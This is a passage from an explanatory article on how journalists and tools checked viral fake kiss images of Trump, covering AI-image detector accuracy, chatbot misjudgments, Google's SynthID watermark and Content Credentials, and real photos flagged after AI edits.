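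Each test has weaknesses. Chrysidis and colleagues labelled their pictures largely with software, and when they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels, so some of the apparent errors are wrong labels. Ali's real photographs are at least twelve years old and differ from the AI-generated pictures in many ways besides their origin, which may have made the two groups easier to separate. None of the three tests included ZeroGPT or imagedetector.com, so they show that such mistakes are common but not how often those two websites make them.

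Companies' own claims are a poor guide to accuracy. Community Forensics reported an accuracy of 89%, but an independent test later found 75%, and Ali got 54%. Hive promises "human-level accuracy" on its website, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. People got 62% of the pictures right in the Microsoft quiz, so a detector could match them and still be wrong more than a third of the time.

### Why the chatbots missed the sixth finger

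In the tests by Chrysidis and by Yu, the chatbot models did better on average than the specialised detectors, which is surprising given Claude's answer about the hand. Chatbots and detectors approach the task differently.

A chatbot that accepts pictures also converts them into numbers, but it then uses the numbers to predict an answer word by word. Developers train it on many descriptions of pictures and answers to questions about them. When a user asks whether a picture is real, the likely answer resembles a photographer's comments on light, focus and anatomy. Unless the chatbot runs separate software, it doesn't measure the angle of a shadow or count fingers. It can call hands "anatomically consistent" because most hands in pictures are and the phrase fits the rest of the answer.

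Even the accurate parts of Claude's answer were weak evidence. Image generators learn from photographs, so their pictures usually have soft backgrounds and matching shadows too, and these features do little to distinguish them from real ones. The number of fingers could have helped, but Claude got it wrong.

Other chatbots make similar mistakes. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) describes AI-generated screenshots of a film page, a news site and a drinks order that chatbot models rated as real with high confidence. The models' explanations cited the consistent layout, crisp text and lack of visible flaws. Yu and colleagues found a similar case in a fake picture of the Hollywood sign during a wildfire. A GPT model accepted it as real because the lighting and terrain fitted a real fire. Kimi, a Chinese model, rejected it because the letters and flames looked irregular and the real sign had survived the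 fire.

Knowledge of events explains some of the chatbots' advantage, and the text around a picture explains more. Yu and colleagues had both the complete post and a crop showing only the picture for 126 of the AI images. Cropping raised the detectors' average true positive rate by 5 percentage points, since it removed unrelated text and buttons, but lowered the chatbots' rate by almost 13 points. On the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and the text of the claim, the chatbots' rate fell by 45 points. In one case, a GPT model rejected a picture of a train because it carried the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then accepted the same picture as plausible news footage once the logo was gone.

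The September kiss picture had few such clues. No article describes a visible AI logo on it, and Trump often plays golf, so the setting doesn't contradict what a chatbot has learned about him. The chatbot had to judge the picture by its appearance, which was realistic except for the hand.

Yu and colleagues gave the chatbots only the image, and turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it to low where the models allowed it. A chatbot that could reason for longer and search the web might do better. The study didn't include any Claude models, so its figures don't show how typical Claude's mistake was.

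Researchers already use chatbots as detectors in large studies. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, after testing it on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated. Its labels matched the earlier ones on 78% of the images, but it missed about a third of the AI-generated ones (16.5% of all 340). That miss rate is acceptable for a cautious estimate of how much AI content campaigns post, since the researchers know roughly how many images they are missing, but it makes the model much less useful for checking a single picture.

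### The Trump–Clinton picture

Detectors had failed on a picture of Trump before. In November 2025, after Trump signed a law requiring the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, an image spread that appeared to show him kneeling and unbuckling Bill Clinton's trousers. IBTimes UK's *'Damaging' Trump–Clinton Photo Sets Internet Ablaze In Furious AI Authenticity Row* reports that some users linked it to a photo mentioned in an email by Epstein's brother Mark. Many detection tools rated the image as unlikely to be AI-generated, according to Snopes' *Alleged Trump-Clinton photo, 'Born in America Act' rumor & Campbell's Soup*, but the Snopes reporter Nur Ibrahim found many inconsistencies showing that someone had manipulated it.

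Snopes says only that the image was manipulated "in some way". If somebody assembled it by hand from real photographs, it was fake even though the tools were right that no AI generator had made it. Most people who upload a picture want to know whether the scene took place, which an AI-image detector can't determine.

Small edits to real photographs are especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues found the originals of 20 AI-edited pictures. For 17 of them, most of the tools accepted both versions as real. One edited photograph had been used as evidence that somebody had cleared a fire hazard, but an AI tool had removed two parked vehicles from the picture. None of the 24 tools accepted that photograph's original and rejected the edit.

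### The case for using detectors

Many AI-generated pictures carry no readable mark, so a detector is the only automatic test available for them. Ali looked for OpenAI's watermark in 200 of his AI-generated pictures and found it in only 36, mainly because the company began adding it several days after the generator's release. Hive flagged 168 of the 200, including at least 132 (80%) of the 164 without the watermark. It flagged none of the 200 real photographs, a result compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.8%.

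Hive had an advantage over the free detectors in Ali's test, which were older than GPT-Image-2. Its developers had evidently trained it on pictures from that generator, because it named GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of most of the pictures it flagged. Konstantinidou and colleagues collected 10,000 pictures from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, and raised the AUC of several detectors by an average of 27% by using more varied training pictures and better cropping, among other changes. But their AI-generated pictures came from accounts that openly share such work, and are probably easier to recognise than a political hoax.

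Fact-checkers have also used detectors successfully. In Duke's *Image Showing Melania Trump Kissing Jeffrey Epstein On The Lips Is NOT Real* (2025), Hive rated another fake kiss 98.8% likely to be AI. For the picture of Trump with the frightened girl, Lead Stories got 99.9% from Hive and 99% from Sightengine, another commercial detector. Both articles treat the score as a probability, the same mistake as trusting "93% real", though here the verdicts were right. These cases don't show how often detectors succeed, because fact-checkers have less reason to publish a score that contradicts their article.

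A verdict of "AI" can still be much stronger evidence than a verdict of "real". One of the detectors in Yu and colleagues' test flagged only 23% of the fakes but fewer than 2% of the real photographs. If a picture has a 50% chance of being fake, a flag from this detector raises that chance to 93%, while a verdict of "real" lowers it only to 44%. People who posted ZeroGPT's result as proof that the kiss was real relied on the kind of verdict that detectors most often get wrong.

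Farid, who has a stake in detection tools because he founded the detection company GetReal, told Gizmodo that imperfect tools are still worth using. He compared them to door locks, which people use even though a burglar can pick them. For the golf-course pictures on USAtoss, Lead Stories relied on the watermark and reported no detector score.

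## How the invisible watermark was read

ZeroGPT rated one of the December images "93% real", but the image already carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools, which detectors like ZeroGPT can't read. The watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023 and OpenAI now also uses. *SYNTHID-IMAGE* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's researchers built and tested it.

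Google's software adds the mark to the finished picture. Some other methods build the mark into the generating process, which ties it to one generator and can require a separate reader for each. Google wanted a single system for all its present and future generators. A mark that can be added to any finished picture is also easy to offer to other companies, which is how it ended up in pictures from ChatGPT. The drawback is that the software has to change every picture slightly.

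### How a change too faint to see can be found

An older, much simpler kind of watermark shows why this is possible. It can be added, for example, to a grey picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. The marking program randomly assigns a plus or a minus to each of the 262,144 pixels and keeps the list secret. It then makes every plus pixel one step brighter and every minus pixel one step darker, a change hardly anyone could see.

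Looking for the mark requires the same list. A program adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts the brightness of the minus pixels. In an unmarked picture the two sums nearly cancel, because the list is unrelated to what the picture shows. If the pixels typically differ from the average brightness by 50 steps, the remainder is usually around 25,600 in either direction. In a marked picture each pixel adds one step to the result, for a total of 262,144, or about ten times the usual remainder. Even a quarter of the picture would give a result about five times the remainder expected by chance from an area that size.

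SynthID replaces the fixed list with two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that detects it. The encoder's changes depend on the picture, which makes it harder to copy the mark from one picture to another.

### Training the encoder and the decoder

Gowal and colleagues call the encoder f and the decoder g. The encoder turns a picture x into a marked picture f(x). A function d measures how different the two look to a person, and the difference d(x, f(x)) has to stay below a limit, ε. Within that limit, training looks for the encoder and decoder that make this penalty as small as possible, on average over many pictures:

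ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

Here τ is a random change such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The correct answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. The first term is large when the decoder fails to detect the mark in an altered picture, and the second is large when it detects a mark that isn't there. Because the training software keeps altering the pictures, a pattern that disappears under compression results in a high penalty, and the two networks learn to use patterns that survive the changes.

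A higher limit ε would allow a stronger mark that is easier to detect, but people might begin to notice it. The researchers didn't trust any formula to predict when that would happen, so they relied heavily on human viewers. Team members tried to pick out the marked picture when it was shown beside the original. The goal was for them to succeed only 40% to 60% of the time, close to chance, even though they could zoom in and had learned what earlier versions of the mark looked like. Outside raters saw one picture at a time, with or without the mark, and looked for flaws.

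Some pictures, such as logos, pixel art and drawings with large areas of one colour, are hard to mark invisibly, and Google can choose to leave them unmarked. A golf course picture showing grass, trees and creased clothing has plenty of texture, so it ought to be easy to mark.

### The threshold and the payload

The decoder gives every picture a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a mark. Gowal and colleagues set the threshold after training, using pictures that they know to be unmarked. For a new picture they calculate:

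p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

If the researchers have 9,999 unmarked pictures and nine of them score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If the checker reports a mark only when p is 0.1% or lower, it will wrongly flag at most about one unmarked picture in a thousand, as long as the pictures people upload resemble the comparison set. The researchers can do the same with marked pictures and have the checker give no verdict when a score falls between the two groups.

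A company knows which pictures it has watermarked, so it can measure how often its checker flags unmarked ones. The percentage from ZeroGPT has no comparable fixed meaning.

The mark can also hold a short message, called the payload. In SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, the payload is 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. That is enough for about 9 × 10^40 different messages, but at 17 bytes it is too short for a caption. Gowal and colleagues write that when several companies use the same watermarking service, the payload has to distinguish them. This is presumably how Google's website can identify OpenAI as the source of a mark, though neither company has explained what its payloads contain.

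Reading the whole message is harder than detecting that a mark is there. If the decoder reads each digit correctly 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all 136 right only 87% of the time. Repeating some of the information helps. Google separates detecting the mark from reading the message, so a damaged picture can still count as marked when part of the message is unreadable.

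### Google's test of the mark

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O by watermarking 10,000 photographs and applying 30 kinds of change to them, including rotation, mirroring, noise, photo filters and overlaid text or logos. They chose changes that anyone can make on a phone or in a social media app and that leave the subject of the picture intact. Keith Edwards's thumbnail has this kind of change, with "WTF" written across the kiss.

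At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures, SynthID-O's decoder found the watermark in 99.98% of the altered pictures on average, and in 99.72% at the harshest settings. The best competing system averaged 90.62%, in a comparison that included systems from Adobe, Microsoft and Meta.

These are Google's own figures for its partner version. Google also chose the 30 changes and trains its decoder to withstand such changes, so the test somewhat favours its system. OpenAI's deployment may use a different version of the mark, picture size or threshold. A picture that has circulated on social media for a week may also have gone through several apps and screenshots in an order nobody recorded.

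The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a real hoax, a fake picture of the Republican senator Mitch McConnell that spread in 2026 after he went to hospital in June. The mark was still readable after people had shared screenshots of the picture on several platforms. The case shows that a mark can survive this but not how often it does, because a fake that had lost its mark wouldn't have led to this headline.

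If the public checkers performed as well as SynthID-O did in the test, a positive result would be very strong evidence of a mark. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pictures carry one. The checker would flag nearly all of them and about one of the other 900, so a flagged picture would have a 99% chance of carrying a mark. A mark means that a company's AI tool processed the picture, which can also happen to a real photograph.

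The 99.98% comes from a Google test that counted only pictures carrying Google's mark, while the detectors in Yu and colleagues' test had to recognise fakes from any source. The figure therefore doesn't show that SynthID catches more fakes than a detector does.

### Content Credentials and why reposting loses them

OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to its images as a second signal. These follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Meta. The program that makes a picture adds a record to the file, and this record can include the tool used and the time of creation. The program then computes a short digest of the picture and the record and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the picture or the record without signing it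 again, the check fails.

When a Content Credentials record survives, it is more informative than SynthID. For instance, it might show that the clear kiss picture was created on 13 September, whereas no watermark result has shown when the picture was made. But the record is usually stored in the file alongside the pixels and is easily lost. A platform may compress an uploaded picture into a new file and leave the record out. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so it doesn't include the record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also mentions that resizing a picture or changing its file format can remove the record. OpenAI says it uses both signals for this reason, since a watermark in the pixels is copied along with them.

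Lead Stories' *FAKE Photos Of Barron Trump, Justin Trudeau Present False Comparison* (2026) describes a typical check. The fact-checkers uploaded two circulating pictures to OpenAI's checker in June. It found a SynthID watermark in both pictures but no Content Credentials.

None of the published accounts of the kiss pictures mentions Content Credentials in any copy. That isn't surprising, because journalists checked copies from social media or from a website of unknown ownership. If the maker used ChatGPT and kept the original download, that file probably still holds a signed record.

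Content Credentials can also help show that a photograph is real. According to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, the company's Pixel 10 phones sign pictures as the camera takes them, and Meta will label such pictures on Instagram. A passer-by who had photographed a real kiss with one of these phones could have produced a signed file. Many cameras don't sign pictures, so a missing signature isn't evidence that a picture is fake.

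### Which checker reads whose marks

OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It had apparently started a little earlier, because Ali found OpenAI's watermark in some pictures from the week after GPT-Image-2 came out in April. Google named the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs as other new users. By then, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion of its own images and videos.

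OpenAI also opened a checking page to the public on 19 May, so anyone who had the clear September picture could have looked for an OpenAI mark on the first evening. The page checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials, but it only recognises signals from OpenAI's tools.

Google's website took longer to reach the public. Google announced it on 20 May 2025 as a way to find the mark in images from its AI (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*), but for more than a year only selected testers could use it. Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Gizmodo dates the opening to September, but Google's own post is the better source.

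The table shows which marks each checker reads, according to Simons's *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

| Checker | SynthID marks it reads | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Google Search and Chrome | Google's only | Gemini and Search by May 2026, Chrome afterwards |
| OpenAI's checking page | OpenAI's only | since 19 May 2026 |
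| SynthID.com | Google's, OpenAI's, NVIDIA's and Kakao's, with Apple's to follow | since 7 October 2026 |

The journalists who checked the first picture in mid-September therefore had to try each company's tool separately. By late November, one upload to SynthID.com was enough. The site still asks people to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Simons complains that there is no other way to use it. That may be one reason people turn to sites such as ZeroGPT.

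The companies describe a positive result in slightly different words. SynthID.com uses "made or edited" and notes that somebody may have edited the picture further since. OpenAI says its checking page finds signs that a file "was processed by OpenAI tools". Its help page uses "generated by, or exported from" and adds that a result doesn't show who made the picture or why, or whether the picture is accurate and in its proper context. "Processed by" is the safest guide, because it covers both a scene that ChatGPT invented and an existing picture that ChatGPT brightened.

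### The results for the kiss pictures

Journalists have published the following watermark results. The September results for Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC come from the account by Nover and Waldvogel.

| Picture | Who checked it | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, probably the clear version | Novak, by 15 September | Gemini | no SynthID mark |
| September, clear version | Sardarizadeh, by 17 September | OpenAI's checker | flagged as OpenAI's |
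| September, blurry version, first attempts | Sardarizadeh | OpenAI's and Google's checkers | no flag |
| September, blurry version, a copy he found later | Sardarizadeh | a Google checker | flagged |
| December, pixelated version | Novak, by 1 December | SynthID.com | OpenAI's mark |
| December, sharper version | Novak, by 1 December | SynthID.com | OpenAI's mark |
| USAtoss, three pictures | Lead Stories, 27 November | SynthID.com | OpenAI's mark in all three |

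Snopes also found a watermark in September. Rozsa quotes Kaivan Shroff's summary that the clearest version carried a watermark showing that somebody had edited it with AI tools. Nover and Waldvogel ran pictures through both companies' checkers themselves, but the results they give for each version come from Sardarizadeh.

The USAtoss results are the best documented. Lead Stories quotes the result and shows a screenshot for each picture, and it saved the results in the Internet Archive less than an hour after the time stamp on the archived copy of its story. If a checker wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand, the chance of three independent false alarms is one in a billion. Three similar pictures from one website aren't fully independent, so the real chance is higher, but a false alarm is still a poor explanation.

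Novak found the mark in both versions of the December images. The sharper version could have picked it up from the AI tool that sharpened it, even if the original picture was real. That doesn't explain the mark in the pixelated version, unless someone had also put that version through an OpenAI tool or had made it from the sharper one. Novak adds that the mark remains after editing in Adobe Photoshop. He doesn't list the edits, but this fits Google's finding that ordinary changes rarely hide the mark.

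### Why Gemini found no SynthID mark

Gemini's answer to Novak seems to contradict the flag that Sardarizadeh got from OpenAI's checker. Since OpenAI's watermark is SynthID, a reader could easily conclude that one of the tools was wrong.

Both answers can be correct, because Gemini reads only Google's marks. A picture with OpenAI's mark but not Google's gets a "no" from Gemini and a "yes" from OpenAI's checker. Novak's article explained that Google adds SynthID to all images from its own products, so a careful reader could take Gemini's "no" to mean "no sign of Google's tools", but it is easy to misread "no SynthID" as "no watermark".

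Novak may also have checked a different copy from Sardarizadeh's. His article links to Mykhailo Rohoza's post, so he probably gave Gemini the clear picture from there. Nobody says which clear copy Sardarizadeh used.

ChatGPT's answer to Novak is odder, because it leaned towards the photo being real, yet OpenAI's own checker flagged the clear version within two days. The answer was apparently based on the picture's appearance, without a check for the company's watermark. A user who wants the watermark result has to use the checking page.

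### The marks on the September versions

Nover and Waldvogel write that the flag on the clear version indicated that OpenAI's tools had created it, but the result doesn't establish that. If Rohoza enhanced a blurry copy in ChatGPT, as he says, his version should carry OpenAI's watermark no matter who or what made the blurry one. If Sardarizadeh checked Rohoza's copy, the flag confirms Rohoza's account of the editing but doesn't show where the scene came from.

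No published account gives a watermark result for Edwards's thumbnail. If the thumbnail is independent of Rohoza's edit and also carries OpenAI's mark, Rohoza can't be the source of that mark.

The blurry version is harder to interpret. If Sardarizadeh used Gemini or Google Search to check the copy that finally triggered a flag, that copy carried a mark from Google's tools. But he may have used Google's detector, which some journalists had early access to and which may already have read other companies' marks. Nover and Waldvogel don't say which tool he used.

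If the blurry copy did carry Google's mark and the clear one OpenAI's, at least one of the marks must come from later processing, since only one tool can have produced the scene first. Two histories fit:

- A Google tool made the scene. Rohoza found a blurry copy and enhanced it in ChatGPT, which added OpenAI's mark.
- An OpenAI tool made the scene. Somebody blurred it, and another person tried to sharpen the result with a Google tool.

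Hany Farid's explanation resembles the second history. Gemini's negative answer to Novak also fits the second, but it fits the first only if Google's watermark didn't survive in the clear copy. The second is therefore somewhat more likely, though this judgment rests on a chatbot's report about a copy that Novak doesn't identify.

Checking more copies also makes a false alarm more likely. Sardarizadeh doesn't seem to have published how many he checked, but if he checked 20, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one would be about 2%. The true figure would be lower because copies of one picture tend to get similar scores. A false alarm is therefore unlikely, but the blurry version's flag is weaker evidence than two flags on two December copies.

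### What a negative result means

When OpenAI's checker finds no signal in a picture, it gives no verdict on the picture's origin. The company's help page lists reasons it may find none in an image made with OpenAI's own tools. The image may date from before the company introduced these signals, or it may come from a product or file type that doesn't support them. The signals can also degrade as a picture is changed, and a determined person can remove them.

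The larger gap is that many fakes never had a SynthID mark. A picture from a generator that doesn't use SynthID gets the same empty result as a photograph, and so does a fake pieced together by hand.

Failing to find a watermark can be weak evidence that a picture is real. In Ali's sample, only 18% of the AI-generated pictures carried OpenAI's watermark. If a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is fake, and 18% of such fakes carry a readable watermark, finding none lowers that chance only to 45%. A verdict of "real" from an average detector in Yu and colleagues' test would lower it by the same amount. The share of watermarked images must have grown since April, at least among pictures from ChatGPT, but nobody has measured it for political hoaxes.

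A negative result is stronger evidence when the person checking has a particular source in mind. If someone claims to have made a picture in ChatGPT last week and still has the file, OpenAI's checker should find a signal in it, so a negative result would count against the claim. A negative result on a blurry copy of unknown age from X, such as the ones Sardarizadeh tried first, is much weaker evidence.

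## When a real photograph carries an AI watermark

People can misread a positive result as easily as a negative one. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, while the December images were spreading, X users ran a family photograph through the same checkers and concluded that a congressman had fabricated it.

### Khanna's football photo

On Saturday 28 November 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who has been considering a run for president, posted a picture of himself and his father watching the Michigan–Ohio State football game on television. The post's ID number shows it went up at 18:24 UTC, early afternoon in Washington. *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026) reports that X users uploaded the picture to SynthID.com and to OpenAI's checking page, and both flagged it.

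Viewers also spotted garbled lettering in the picture, according to Political Wire's *Ro Khanna’s Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026). *Indian American Rep. Ro Khanna admits using AI to edit family photo* (Mullick, 2026) mentions distorted faces in the framed family pictures and irregularities on the television screen. Users added a Community Note to the post that read, "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool." Many people replied as if the whole scene were invented. *Dem Rep Clears Up AI Mystery in Photo With Dad* (Hartley, 2026) quotes a user who asked why Khanna had faked "a picture of you and your dad watching a game".

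Khanna explained the edit twice on Sunday. In his first reply, posted at 12:57 UTC and linked in Marsden's *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*, he wrote that "we" had used AI to blur "one of the family pictures" for privacy. About an hour and a half later, he wrote of "some family photos" and attached what he called the original picture, with white boxes over those photos. He added that a vent in the room was "really like that", evidently because people had taken it for another AI mistake.

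The checkers didn't flag the version with the white boxes. CNN's Jake Tapper also asked Khanna for the photograph from before the AI edit and found no OpenAI signals in it. Mullick reports that the original appeared authentic to Tapper, but doesn't say what else Tapper examined. Neither negative result proves much alone, but to fake the photograph, Khanna would have needed to produce a second, unmarked version of the same room within a day, and the much simpler explanation is that he had a real photograph.

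His explanation still understated the edit. Novak found that the people in two of the framed photos were distorted beyond recognition and that a third photo had disappeared. The odd television screen had nothing to do with privacy, so the AI tool probably changed more than Khanna had asked for, though he hasn't published his prompt. The posted picture was an AI-edited image of a real scene, so the Community Note calling it "AI-generated" was wrong. The note was still there on 30 November.

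### Reingold's election-night photo

Earlier that month, a reporter had the same problem with a more significant edit. Olivia Reingold of The Free Press, a conservative outlet, attended the election-night party of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race. She posted a picture of a woman's shoes and handbag and listed the luxury brands she had seen there, starting with "Valentino heels, a Chanel bag". Landymore (2026), in *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters*, interprets the post as a jab at Democrats for being rich and out of touch.

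The published dates for this post conflict. Novak gives "Oct. 3" in his text and "Nov. 3" in a caption, while the copy embedded in Landymore's article is dated 4 November. The post's ID number shows that it went up at 01:58 UTC on 4 November, which was 8:58 p.m. on Tuesday 3 November in Michigan. The October date is therefore a mistake, and the two November dates differ only because of time zones.

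Readers noticed a glossy sheen in the image, and checkers found OpenAI's watermark. *Vanity Fair* objected that the bag didn't match any style Chanel had sold, that the shoes were oddly proportioned, and that the straps had several punched holes that the real Valentino model lacks. On 5 November Reingold wrote that she had used ChatGPT "to brighten and sharpen" the image. She said "the observation holds" and insisted that the woman was real and had been wearing those items.

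Reingold may well be right about the brands, but the processed picture can't show it. People identify a Chanel bag by its stitching, clasp and proportions, and sharpening software makes up this kind of fine detail. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* makes the same objection more rudely, and argues that an invented detail is a falsehood even if nobody meant to deceive. The objections from *Vanity Fair* don't prove that Reingold was wrong. ChatGPT may have spoiled the details of a genuine bag, or the bag may have been an imitation. Only the unprocessed photograph could help to settle which, and neither Novak nor The A.V. Club reports that anyone checked it.

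Khanna was watching football with his father, as he claimed, and the edit to the frames on the wall didn't change that. Reingold's edit altered the objects her post was about. The watermark checkers gave the same kind of result for both images.

### Why a small request marks the whole file

When a person asks a chatbot to blur one face in a photograph, an image model uses the photograph and the request to generate a new picture, though the person may expect only the face to be changed. The service then watermarks the new picture before the user downloads it.

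The size of the requested edit makes no difference, because the encoder that Gowal and colleagues describe works on the finished picture. It receives no information about which pixels came from a camera and which came from a model. Some editing tools paste the untouched parts of the original back into place, but if the encoder runs after that step, it marks those parts too. Novak therefore warns that any use of an AI tool, however minor, may leave a watermark on the entire image.

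An AI editing tool can add a watermark that viewers wouldn't notice, and its image model may separately redraw things nobody mentioned. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes asking only for a dog. The tool also changed her face, and she took the result as a judgement on what a better version of her would look like. Khanna's missing family photo is probably another such side effect. Drawing a white box with a phone's ordinary photo editor has neither effect, because it uses no image model or watermark encoder.

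### What locating the edit would add

Much of the row over Khanna's picture might have been avoided if the checkers had shown which parts of it AI had changed. Gowal and colleagues name "fractional watermarks", which cover only part of a piece of content, as a problem for future work.

The simple plus-and-minus watermark described earlier shows one reason this is hard. Suppose the program marks only a framed photo on the wall, 50 pixels wide and 50 high. At one step per pixel, the mark adds 2,500 to the result, but the usual chance remainder for an area that size is also about 2,500. Even a checker that is given the right spot can't reliably tell the mark from chance.

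A checker that doesn't know where to look has to search the whole picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has room for 100 separate squares of that size. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, about one unmarked picture in ten will produce at least one false alarm. A trained neural network can do better than this simple scheme, but it also has less information to work with in a small area.

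Watermark Anything, a system from Meta, can mark separate areas of a picture, and its decoder maps where it finds a mark. It was the closest competitor in Google's test of SynthID, but that test used it to mark whole pictures, so the result doesn't show how well it would find one blurred frame.

A map might have cleared Khanna on the first evening by showing marks over the family photos and none over the two men. This assumes that ChatGPT marked only the pixels it generated and kept the rest from the camera. If the model redrew the entire picture, an accurate map would show marks everywhere and add no information. A map wouldn't have helped with Reingold's photo, because brightening and sharpening affect the whole image. The same is true of what Mykhailo Rohoza says he did to the September picture.

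### What a positive result proves

OpenAI's wording for a positive result, "processed by" or "generated by, or exported from", covers Khanna's picture, since he uploaded a photograph to ChatGPT and downloaded an edited version. But the Community Note called it "AI-generated", and the users who replied to Khanna went further and assumed that the afternoon had never happened.

OpenAI is partly to blame for the misunderstanding. Its help page introduces the signals as a way to learn "whether content was generated with OpenAI tools", and the heading above its instructions for checking a file uses almost the same words. Somebody who reads only the headings would write the note that Khanna got. Novak makes a similar slip in his article on the December images. He first writes that the watermark shows they were "created with OpenAI's tools", and only later uses Khanna's photo to explain that a watermark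 can't show whether an image is fake.

A positive result is still evidence that a picture is fake, but its strength depends on how many real photographs have been through an AI tool. Suppose that 60% of fakes carry a readable OpenAI mark and that the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures. (The 60% is made up, as nobody knows the true share.) If people never edited real photographs with ChatGPT, a fake would be 600 times as likely to be flagged as a real photograph, and a flag would raise the probability that a picture is fake from 50% to 99.8%. If 6% of real photographs had gone through ChatGPT, a fake would be only about ten times as likely to be flagged, and a flag would raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

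The technology works equally well in both calculations. The flag becomes weaker evidence of an invented scene only because more people use chatbots for small jobs, and Novak expects that trend to continue.

In October, Trump posted a picture comparing an old White House column with a restored one. Google's tool labelled it "made or edited with OpenAI", according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026). That label would fit either a sharpened photograph of a finished column or a "before" photograph turned into an "after". The doubts about the column came from the picture's content. Reddit users counted different numbers of steps on the two sides of the restored column, neither of which matched the "before" picture, and the camera angle and fine detail in the two pictures were suspiciously similar.

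### The OpenAI mark on the clear September image

Rohoza told Nover and Waldvogel that he had asked to "brighten and enhance" a blurry copy, almost the same request as Reingold's. If he did make that request, that alone would explain an OpenAI mark on his version, so a flag on that version doesn't make the scene more or less likely to be fake.

That makes the sixth finger more important, and Rohoza says it was already visible in the blurry copy. He is a more reliable source on what he asked ChatGPT to do than on what it did. Reingold also maintained that her picture showed the same things after processing, but the straps of the shoes suggest that it didn't.

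His two claims pull in opposite directions, so it helps to consider them together:

- If both are true, his edit explains the watermark, but the finger was there before it. A real hand doesn't acquire a sixth finger by being blurred, so the error must come from a generator or from some earlier AI processing.
- If he never used ChatGPT, the watermark needs another source. The simplest one is that an OpenAI tool made the scene, although somebody else could have edited the picture.
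- If he did use ChatGPT but is wrong about the blurry copy, his edit could have produced both the watermark and the finger.

The third possibility is awkward but plausible, because the blurry version shows so little detail. The flag that Shayan Sardarizadeh eventually got on one blurry copy helps somewhat in that case, since people seldom use an AI tool on a picture and leave it blurry. But Hany Farid suggested that somebody may have tried to enhance that version too, and if somebody blurred Rohoza's picture again, that copy could also carry a watermark.

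The remaining evidence is that no original photograph has surfaced. Khanna posted an unflagged version of his photo 20 hours after the flagged one, but since September nobody has produced a camera file of the kiss, no photographer has come forward, and no second picture of the same moment has appeared. This absence is weaker evidence than a confession from the maker would be, but it is the main reason to reject the idea that ChatGPT merely sharpened a real photograph, and it doesn't depend on Rohoza's memory.

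Novak reasons the same way about the December images. He calls them "almost certainly fake" because no reliable source has offered any other evidence that they could be real. He adds that Harp isn't known to play golf with Trump and only travels with him. This is weak evidence, since she could have been on the course without playing.

Inspecting the December images can't rule out that they are real photographs heavily edited with AI. An AI edit can change a face, as it did to Smith's, so heavy editing might also explain the wrong face, the jumbled hat and the watermark. But the same explanation could be used to defend any fake. Even if it were true, the images would be useless as proof, because software would have produced the features a viewer might use to recognise the woman.

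### How to check a flagged picture

A flag from a watermark checker is a reason to ask for more material:

1. **Ask for the original file.** This means the file the camera saved, not a screenshot or a copy downloaded from X. Put it through the same checkers, which should find no AI watermark in a file straight from a camera. Some phones also sign their pictures, so the file may contain Content Credentials. A person may have a good reason not to publish the original, as Khanna did, but can still send it to a journalist. If the person found the picture online, as Rohoza says he did, ask for the link and put the same request to whoever posted that copy.
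2. **Compare the original with the flagged version.** Set both to the same size and go through them area by area. Slight differences in texture are normal after an AI edit, so look for things that have appeared, vanished or changed shape. With the doctored picture of Trump and Xi Jinping, the original photograph revealed that Harp had taken an official's place, as gen-ai.news reports. Then decide whether the change affects what the picture is supposed to prove.
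3. **Look for other pictures of the same moment.** This is possible even if nobody hands over an original. Another guest at El-Sayed's party may have photographed the same handbag, and the play on Khanna's television should match a recording of the game. For the kiss, a useful find would be a photograph or video from another angle that shows the same two people in the same clothes.

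## Weighing the evidence, including official denials

Nobody has provided an original file for either set of kiss pictures, so the verdict has to rest on other findings. A finding is evidence of AI generation only to the extent that it is more common with AI-generated images than with real photographs. If it is equally common with both, it doesn't help, even if it looks suspicious.

### Gizmodo's case against the December images

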